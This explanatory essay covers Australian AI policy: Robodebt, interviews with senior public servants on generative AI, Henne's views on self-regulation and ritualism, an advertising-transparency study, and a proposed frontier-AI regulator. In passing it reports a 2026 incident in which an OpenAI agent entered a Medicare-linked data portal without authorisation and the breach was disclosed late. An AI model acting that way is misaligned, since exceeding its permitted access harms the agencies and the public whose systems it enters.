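Suppose a woman earned $2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year and claimed no benefits. She then lost her job, claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reported no earnings. Her income for the year was $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. By that calculation, she had failed to report $1,000 of income in every fortnight she was out of work, and she would receive a demand for money she did not owe.

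The government stopped relying on averages alone in 2019 and later refunded hundreds of thousands of people. In 2023 a royal commission, a formal public inquiry, concluded that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. A clerk could have done the arithmetic by hand, but automation allowed the government to repeat the error on an enormous scale.

### Generative AI in Australian policy work

For *The future of Generative AI in policy work*, Hart, Dickinson and colleagues (2025) asked senior public servants, who still had Robodebt in mind, about software that produces text, images and other content. Henne is the third of six authors. Between November 2024 and January 2025, the team held 32 interviews, averaging 33 minutes, with 37 people from 22 government bodies, nine of them federal and the rest from six states and territories.

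Some interviewees thought generative AI would transform their work. One asked, "Why improve the candle when you could use a light bulb?" Others thought it was overhyped. Nearly all expected it to assist public servants rather than replace them, partly because many laws require a particular officer to make a decision and answer for it.

They were most comfortable with internal uses, such as taking minutes, searching files, drafting briefs and summarising documents. Agencies that dealt directly with the public or held sensitive records were more cautious. Starting with internal uses makes sense, but these can also affect the public. Interviewees described health professionals who recorded consultations and had AI write the medical notes, and officials who used it to help summarise submissions to public consultations. A mistake in the notes could harm a patient who has never used a chatbot,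 and a summary could omit an objection that only a few people had raised.

Some staff used tools that their agencies had not authorised or had banned. Many had learned to use free tools at home and found the approved ones, often Microsoft Copilot, less capable. One interviewee used ChatGPT for work on a personal iPad and paid for the subscription. Agencies could block websites on work computers, but staff could still use their own devices, where an agency has little chance of checking what they enter or recording the answers. Some interviewees thought existing codes of conduct were enough to deal with this. A ban is likely to work better if the agency also provides a tool that people want to use.

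Several interviewees linked their caution to Robodebt. One said that "the majority of the problems with Robodebt were at a human level" and worried that officials would again fail to question a system's output. Hart and colleagues also attribute fundamental features of the scheme to human calculations and decisions, not to automation alone. Interviewees' usual safeguard was "a human in the loop", meaning a person who checks the output and remains responsible for the decision, but one warned that staff might defer to the software, thinking "maybe it knows something that I don't". A reviewer needs enough time and knowledge to disagree with the software, and a manager who will support that disagreement.

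That knowledge could become scarcer because senior staff were already using AI for minutes and first drafts, tasks through which junior staff had traditionally learned the job. Interviewees also worried about biased or invented answers, the cost of licences, the energy and water that data centres use, and foreign companies' control over Australian data, including data about First Nations people. One pointed out that officials discuss the risks of new tools more readily than the risks of existing practices, in which human decisions also contain errors and bias.

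The authors make three main recommendations:

- Governments should align their strategies for generative AI with their governance arrangements, public service values and environmental commitments.
- They should measure its value, review their plans regularly, keep people in charge of decisions, and record how AI contributed so that they can answer freedom of information requests.
- They should rethink training and support for staff at every level, including senior executives.

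The requirement to keep records is probably the most useful in practice. If an agency relied on a faulty AI summary, investigators could find out who checked it and what they saw. Agencies would still have to decide which uses to record, because logging every minor one, such as correcting punctuation, would waste time and make the important entries harder to find.

The team used public information, professional networks and referrals from other participants to find people who knew about generative AI in government. This is a convenience sample, so the results cannot show what proportion of public servants hold any of these views or use unauthorised tools. The interviewees were also senior and may not have known everything their junior staff were doing. *Senior Public Servants Think GenAI Will Boost Productivity*, in which Dickinson, Hart and colleagues presented the research to a general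 audience in June 2025, cites a Microsoft survey in which 24% of private sector leaders had already deployed generative AI across their organisations, but the interviews provide no comparable figure for government.

The study also reflects an early stage of AI use. Its participants mostly described assistants that drafted or summarised text on request, and some believed that such tools could not produce new ideas. AI systems have since found original mathematical proofs and now carry out long tasks as agents. A public servant can correct a draft before anyone acts on it, but an agent with access to an agency's files and email may act before she checks its work. Agencies that use agents therefore need to decide in advance which actions require a public servant's approval.

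## Self-regulation, ritualism and the timing of AI rules

Some of the public servants in the 2025 study of generative AI thought existing codes of conduct were enough to govern its use. Henne is more sceptical about letting the companies that build AI write and police their own rules, and gave some of her reasons in her interview with Hosking for ANU. In *Unblackboxing How Sociotemporalities Inform AI Accountability*, Hardcastle, Henne and colleagues (2025) examine the common argument that regulators should hold back because technology moves too fast for them.

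### The argument about self-regulation

In Hosking's paraphrase, Henne believes that self-regulation works only in industries with settled norms and values, where people agree on the need to prevent harms, and that even there a government or third party often has to impose sanctions to maintain the norms. Hosking adds that "this does not yet exist in the AI space", which could mean that AI lacks settled norms or that it lacks anyone to enforce them. The evidence for these two claims is different.

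In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed a data portal linked to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, without authorisation. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its slow response, because it had told the government only in September. The norm against unauthorised access was clear, but there was no settled rule about how soon a company must disclose a breach.

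Companies may also accept a norm without acting on it. *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*, an article from ADM+S, an Australian research centre on automated decisions, cites a study in which 78% of corporations were aware of responsible AI practices but only 29% had implemented them.

A defender of industry-led rules could reply that every industry has to work out its norms by trial and error, and that companies can change a bad test within a week, while parliament might take two years. This is a good argument for leaving technical methods to engineers, but it is weaker where the person harmed is not the customer. A vendor that sells scoring software to a tax office has a commercial reason to please the office, but not the worker who receives a mistaken demand for payment.

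The Australian government made its own case for flexibility in the National AI Plan of December 2025. *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, argues that existing laws, most of which do not mention any particular technology, already apply to AI, and that each regulator knows its own sector best. The government added voluntary guidance for businesses, many of which were unsure about their liability. This approach goes beyond pure self-regulation, since consumer law carries penalties and a Treasury review had found that it protects buyers of AI products as well as it protects other consumers.

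An AI company could therefore face punishment in Australia, but ABC News reports that it is unclear whether the Medicare breach broke any Australian law. General laws deal more reliably with a faulty product than with an agent that enters a government website on its own.

Australia's Online Safety Act offers a middle course by letting industry bodies draft codes that a public regulator then enforces. This would be compatible with Henne's argument as Hosking reports it, which requires someone outside the industry to apply sanctions but doesn't require them to write every rule.

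### Ritualism

Enforcement can still produce empty compliance. Henne warned Hosking of "the danger of ritualism", meaning "policy that looks great and says what to do" but is not followed in practice. The American sociologist Robert Merton used the word in 1938 for people who follow rules after giving up on the goals behind them. John Braithwaite, Toni Makkai and Valerie Braithwaite later applied it to the regulation of nursing homes. A home could, for instance, show inspectors immaculate care plans that its nurses never read.

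In Australia, for example, federal agencies covered by the policy on government AI have had to publish a statement about how they use AI since February 2025. ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) describes research led from the University of Sydney that found many departments and agencies had failed to make their statements easy to find or meaningful.

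Ritualism better describes an agency that posts general assurances where few people will look than one that publishes nothing, which has broken the rule. The first can report that it has complied, while someone whose application went through its software learns nothing from the statement. A better check would be to ask ten members of the public to find the statement and work out from it whether AI affects their case.

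### The targeted advertising study

Hardcastle and colleagues studied an earlier attempt at transparency in online advertising. Between 2014 and 2018, researchers designed a prototype, the Targeted Advertising Tracking Extension (TATE), and asked people who knew the industry what they thought of it. Hardcastle collected the data, and Henne contributed to the argument, drafting and editing of the later article, published online in August 2025 and in print in February 2026.

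*Example: an advert for a loan*

Suppose a man reads two articles about debt. Tracking software records the visits, and a data broker's model puts him in a group of people who are probably short of money. When he next opens a news site, an automated auction sells the advertising space to a lender while the page loads. He sees an advert for a loan, but nothing about the broker, the group or the auction.

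TATE was a design for recording all of this. It would list the companies involved, what each one did and how the data changed along the way, in a format computers can read. The designers based it on PROV, an existing web standard for documenting where data comes from. A regulator could use the record to find out who had classed the man as short of money. The designers wanted to give interviewees something concrete to react to and did not intend TATE to be ready for use.

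The researchers interviewed 24 people between 2016 and 2018 in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Australia. The interviewees worked in advertising technology, publishing, non-governmental organisations, public policy and research. In 2024 the team went back to the interviews to look for what they call sociotemporalities, the deadlines, schedules and shared stories about time that shape what people think can be done.

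### Too fast and too early

The most influential of these stories was the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than anyone can make and enforce rules for it. One interviewee from public policy warned against presenting a framework "already obsolete by the time you get to the regulator". Another, from an advertising technology company, told the researchers they had arrived "so late in the game" because voice assistants were already entering people's homes.

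Interviewees also worried about trade secrets and privacy, and one thought that transparency tools for users would shift responsibility to people with little time or technical knowledge. The interviewee from advertising technology said that "profit is about knowing something that other people don't know," and a publisher thought that TATE would wipe out some businesses. The only transparency that still seemed practical was the kind a company could sell, such as letting publishers see some of what advertisers were doing.

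The objections about money don't depend on how fast the technology changes. Hardcastle and colleagues argue that material interests and stories about time reinforced each other. A simpler explanation is that companies that profited from secrecy used the pace of change as a respectable reason to keep it. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the warning about obsolete frameworks came from someone in public policy, but interviews alone can't show how much each reason mattered.

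Other interviewees thought it was too early to intervene. One described a young market full of "dodgy little companies" and speculated that policy might come later, once a few large and competent firms had replaced them. The same person wanted people to decide straight away what they were and were not happy with.

Together these views leave no good time to act, because a rule is premature in a young market and out of date in a mature one. Waiting lets regulators learn what the harms are, but as the British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980, by the time people understand a technology's effects, it is often too entrenched to change easily. A few large firms can also afford more lawyers than many small ones. Anyone who says it is too early to regulate AI should therefore be able to say what they are waiting for.

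Deadlines also mattered. Many publishers were preparing for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018. An employee of one described the company as "a bit of a mess" and thought colleagues would welcome something like TATE afterwards. Hardcastle and colleagues suggest that different timing could have left smaller companies room to try more transparent ways of handling data. This is possible but speculative, since companies had two years' notice of the GDPR and some would probably have put off the work even with a third.

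### What became of the alternatives

Because full transparency seemed impractical, interviewees suggested four other ways to make advertising more accountable. The researchers reviewed later developments to see how each had fared.

| Proposal | How it would work | Position by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Compensatory accountability | Users receive tiny payments for clicking on adverts | Small uptake, for example in the Brave browser |
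| Reversed transparency | Users tell advertisers their own traits and preferences | Did not catch on |
| Direct consumer relationships | Publishers sell subscriptions and cut out data brokers | News publishers still pursue it; many companies now track their own customers directly |
| Competition law | Regulators tackle the dominance of the largest companies | Mixed results; a few companies still dominate browsers and advertising technology |

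The direct approach spread furthest, but partly in a form that does little for accountability. A company that tracks its own customers doesn't need a broker, and the largest companies have the most customers to track.

Interviewees dismissed web standards such as Do Not Track, a browser setting that asked sites not to follow the user, as impractical. Do Not Track did fail, but a similar signal, Global Privacy Control, has since gained ground. One important difference is that the newer signal is legally enforceable in California. In 2022 the state's attorney general reached a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora, partly because it had ignored such signals. This fits Henne's point about sanctions better than it fits the argument about time, because the difference was the penalty for ignoring the request.

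Hardcastle and colleagues conclude that judgements about what is practical are unstable and depend on assumptions about time, risk and innovation. The record partly supports this conclusion. Their strongest case is an opt-out signal, which would not let the man in the example find out who had classed him as short of money. Their review does not show that a tool like TATE would have worked.

The sample also limits what the researchers can claim. They chose people for their knowledge and found others through referrals, so the 24 interviews can show which arguments were in circulation and how people connected them, but not how common each argument was. The original interviews explored uses for TATE. This helps in one way, since nobody had asked the interviewees to complain about pace, but a person who never mentioned time may still have had views on it. The team analysed the answers years later,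 when they could already know which predictions had failed. A study of what people said also cannot establish that stories about time caused the industry to develop as it did.

For AI, the authors advise policymakers not to accept that innovation is inevitable and too fast to regulate. They recommend examining the assumptions about time behind each proposal, looking for moments when change is possible, and designing rules that are "well-timed and paced". They do not offer a timetable. Lawmakers could apply this advice by choosing rules that stay useful as AI changes. A duty to report a serious incident within three days still makes sense when a new model comes out, whereas a list of approved tests may not. Lawmakers could also give small companies later deadlines than large ones.

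### Acute risks and small problems at scale

Henne told Hosking that people in the field can readily spot some acute risks but are "less equipped to identify systemic issues" that look minor. She said these issues could cascade at scale and do widespread harm. Hosking gives no example.

*Example: three letting agents*

Suppose 80,000 good tenants are looking for flats in a city, and each applies to three letting agents. Every agent uses software that wrongly rejects 5% of good tenants. If the three agents use different products whose errors are unrelated, the chance that all three reject a given tenant is 1 in 8,000, so about 10 people are rejected by all three. If the agents use the same product and it makes the same mistakes each time, all three reject the same 4,000 people.

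Each agent sees an error rate of 5% in both cases, so none would discover the problem by checking its own results. Only a body that can compare results across the whole market is likely to notice it. The effects can also spread. Someone who can't rent in the city may have to give up a job there, and the gap in her income may then count against her in the next application.

### Lessons from aviation

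Henne suggested to Hosking that the AI industry could learn from safety-critical industries such as aviation how to encourage best practice and "when and how we should pause things". She did not say which aviation practices she had in mind.

The first is the reporting of small errors. In the United States, pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for promptly reported, unintentional violations. Forty reports of pilots misreading the same runway sign, each minor on its own, point to a fault that the airport can fix. AI has many comparable near misses, but companies have little reason to share them if each one could lead to a lawsuit or bad publicity.

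Aviation regulators can also stop a product from operating. In March 2019 they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX worldwide after two crashes had killed 346 people. The American regulator let it fly again only in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software. The case is also a warning about self-regulation, because the regulator had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing employees.

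The comparison has limits, because airlines, manufacturers and passengers all want to avoid crashes, and crashes are obvious. An unfair rejection by a letting agent's software can go unnoticed, and the agent may not mind it. Pausing is also harder for some AI systems than for others, since a company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. A workable power to pause would have to specify what triggers it, who decides, and what a developer must show before restarting. Hospitals and other users would need a fallback during the pause.

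Hosking does not quote Henne on catastrophic risk, misaligned AI or superintelligence, so Henne's interest in pausing is not evidence that she supports a general halt to advanced AI.

### Australia as a place to test rules

Henne is hopeful about Australia, her adopted country, which she told Hosking is "uniquely equipped to support and pilot different regulatory models". She also mentioned its strong relationships in Asia and the Pacific, where governments want AI under their own control. Strictly speaking, a pilot would test a rule on a small scale and measure the results before extending it. The federal government has instead changed course several times in about a year.

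In 2025 the Australian government dropped a plan for ten mandatory guardrails on AI. Region (2026), a Canberra news site, reports that the government also scrapped a promised advisory body after spending almost $200,000 on the search for experts. The National AI Plan then relied on existing law and a new AI Safety Institute to test systems and advise regulators. In July 2026 the assistant minister Andrew Charlton still expected to pursue safety through "every relevant agency and regulator", according to *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), a page on the website of the independent MP Kate Chaney.

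Later that month, in *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton promised legislated standards, mostly on data centres' use of power and water and on artists' control over their work. Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* treated this as a significant change of direction.

In the Medicare breach, the agent reached public and non-public files, though the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it obtained no personal details. In response, he announced on 10 November 2026 a regulator for frontier AI companies, meaning those with the most advanced models. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and notify the government rapidly of incidents. The government also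 accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including one to consider criminal penalties for egregious breaches of the rules.

The regulator does not exist yet. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026), the government had not set the size of the penalties or a timetable for legislation by 20 November, and it planned to consult further before drafting a bill. Albanese called Australia a "first mover", but the EU has required developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents since August 2025. Hosking's profile of Henne is undated and includes no comment from her on the breach or the proposed regulator.

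The proposal would give the outside body the sanctions her argument calls for. It also fits her remark about acute risk. One dramatic incident, in which no personal details leaked, led to a proposed regulator within five months, whereas the government had abandoned guardrails for high-risk uses of AI in general. A letting agent's scoring software would probably fall outside a law for frontier companies and stay with the existing regulators. Ritualism is a danger here too, because a company could meet a duty to notify by reporting promptly but explaining very little. Independent evaluation would help only if the evaluators had enough access and expertise to find what the company had left out.

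Australia may also find it hard to enforce such rules alone. The Lowy Institute's *Australia wants to regulate AI the way it tamed social media*, a commentary from November 2026, argues that middle powers can set conditions on access to their markets, but that an AI company could dismiss one country's concerns more easily than a bloc's. If so, the regional relationships Henne mentioned could matter as much as the wording of the law. If a neighbour adopted the same reporting duty, companies would find it harder to ignore, and both governments would have a second set of results to learn from.
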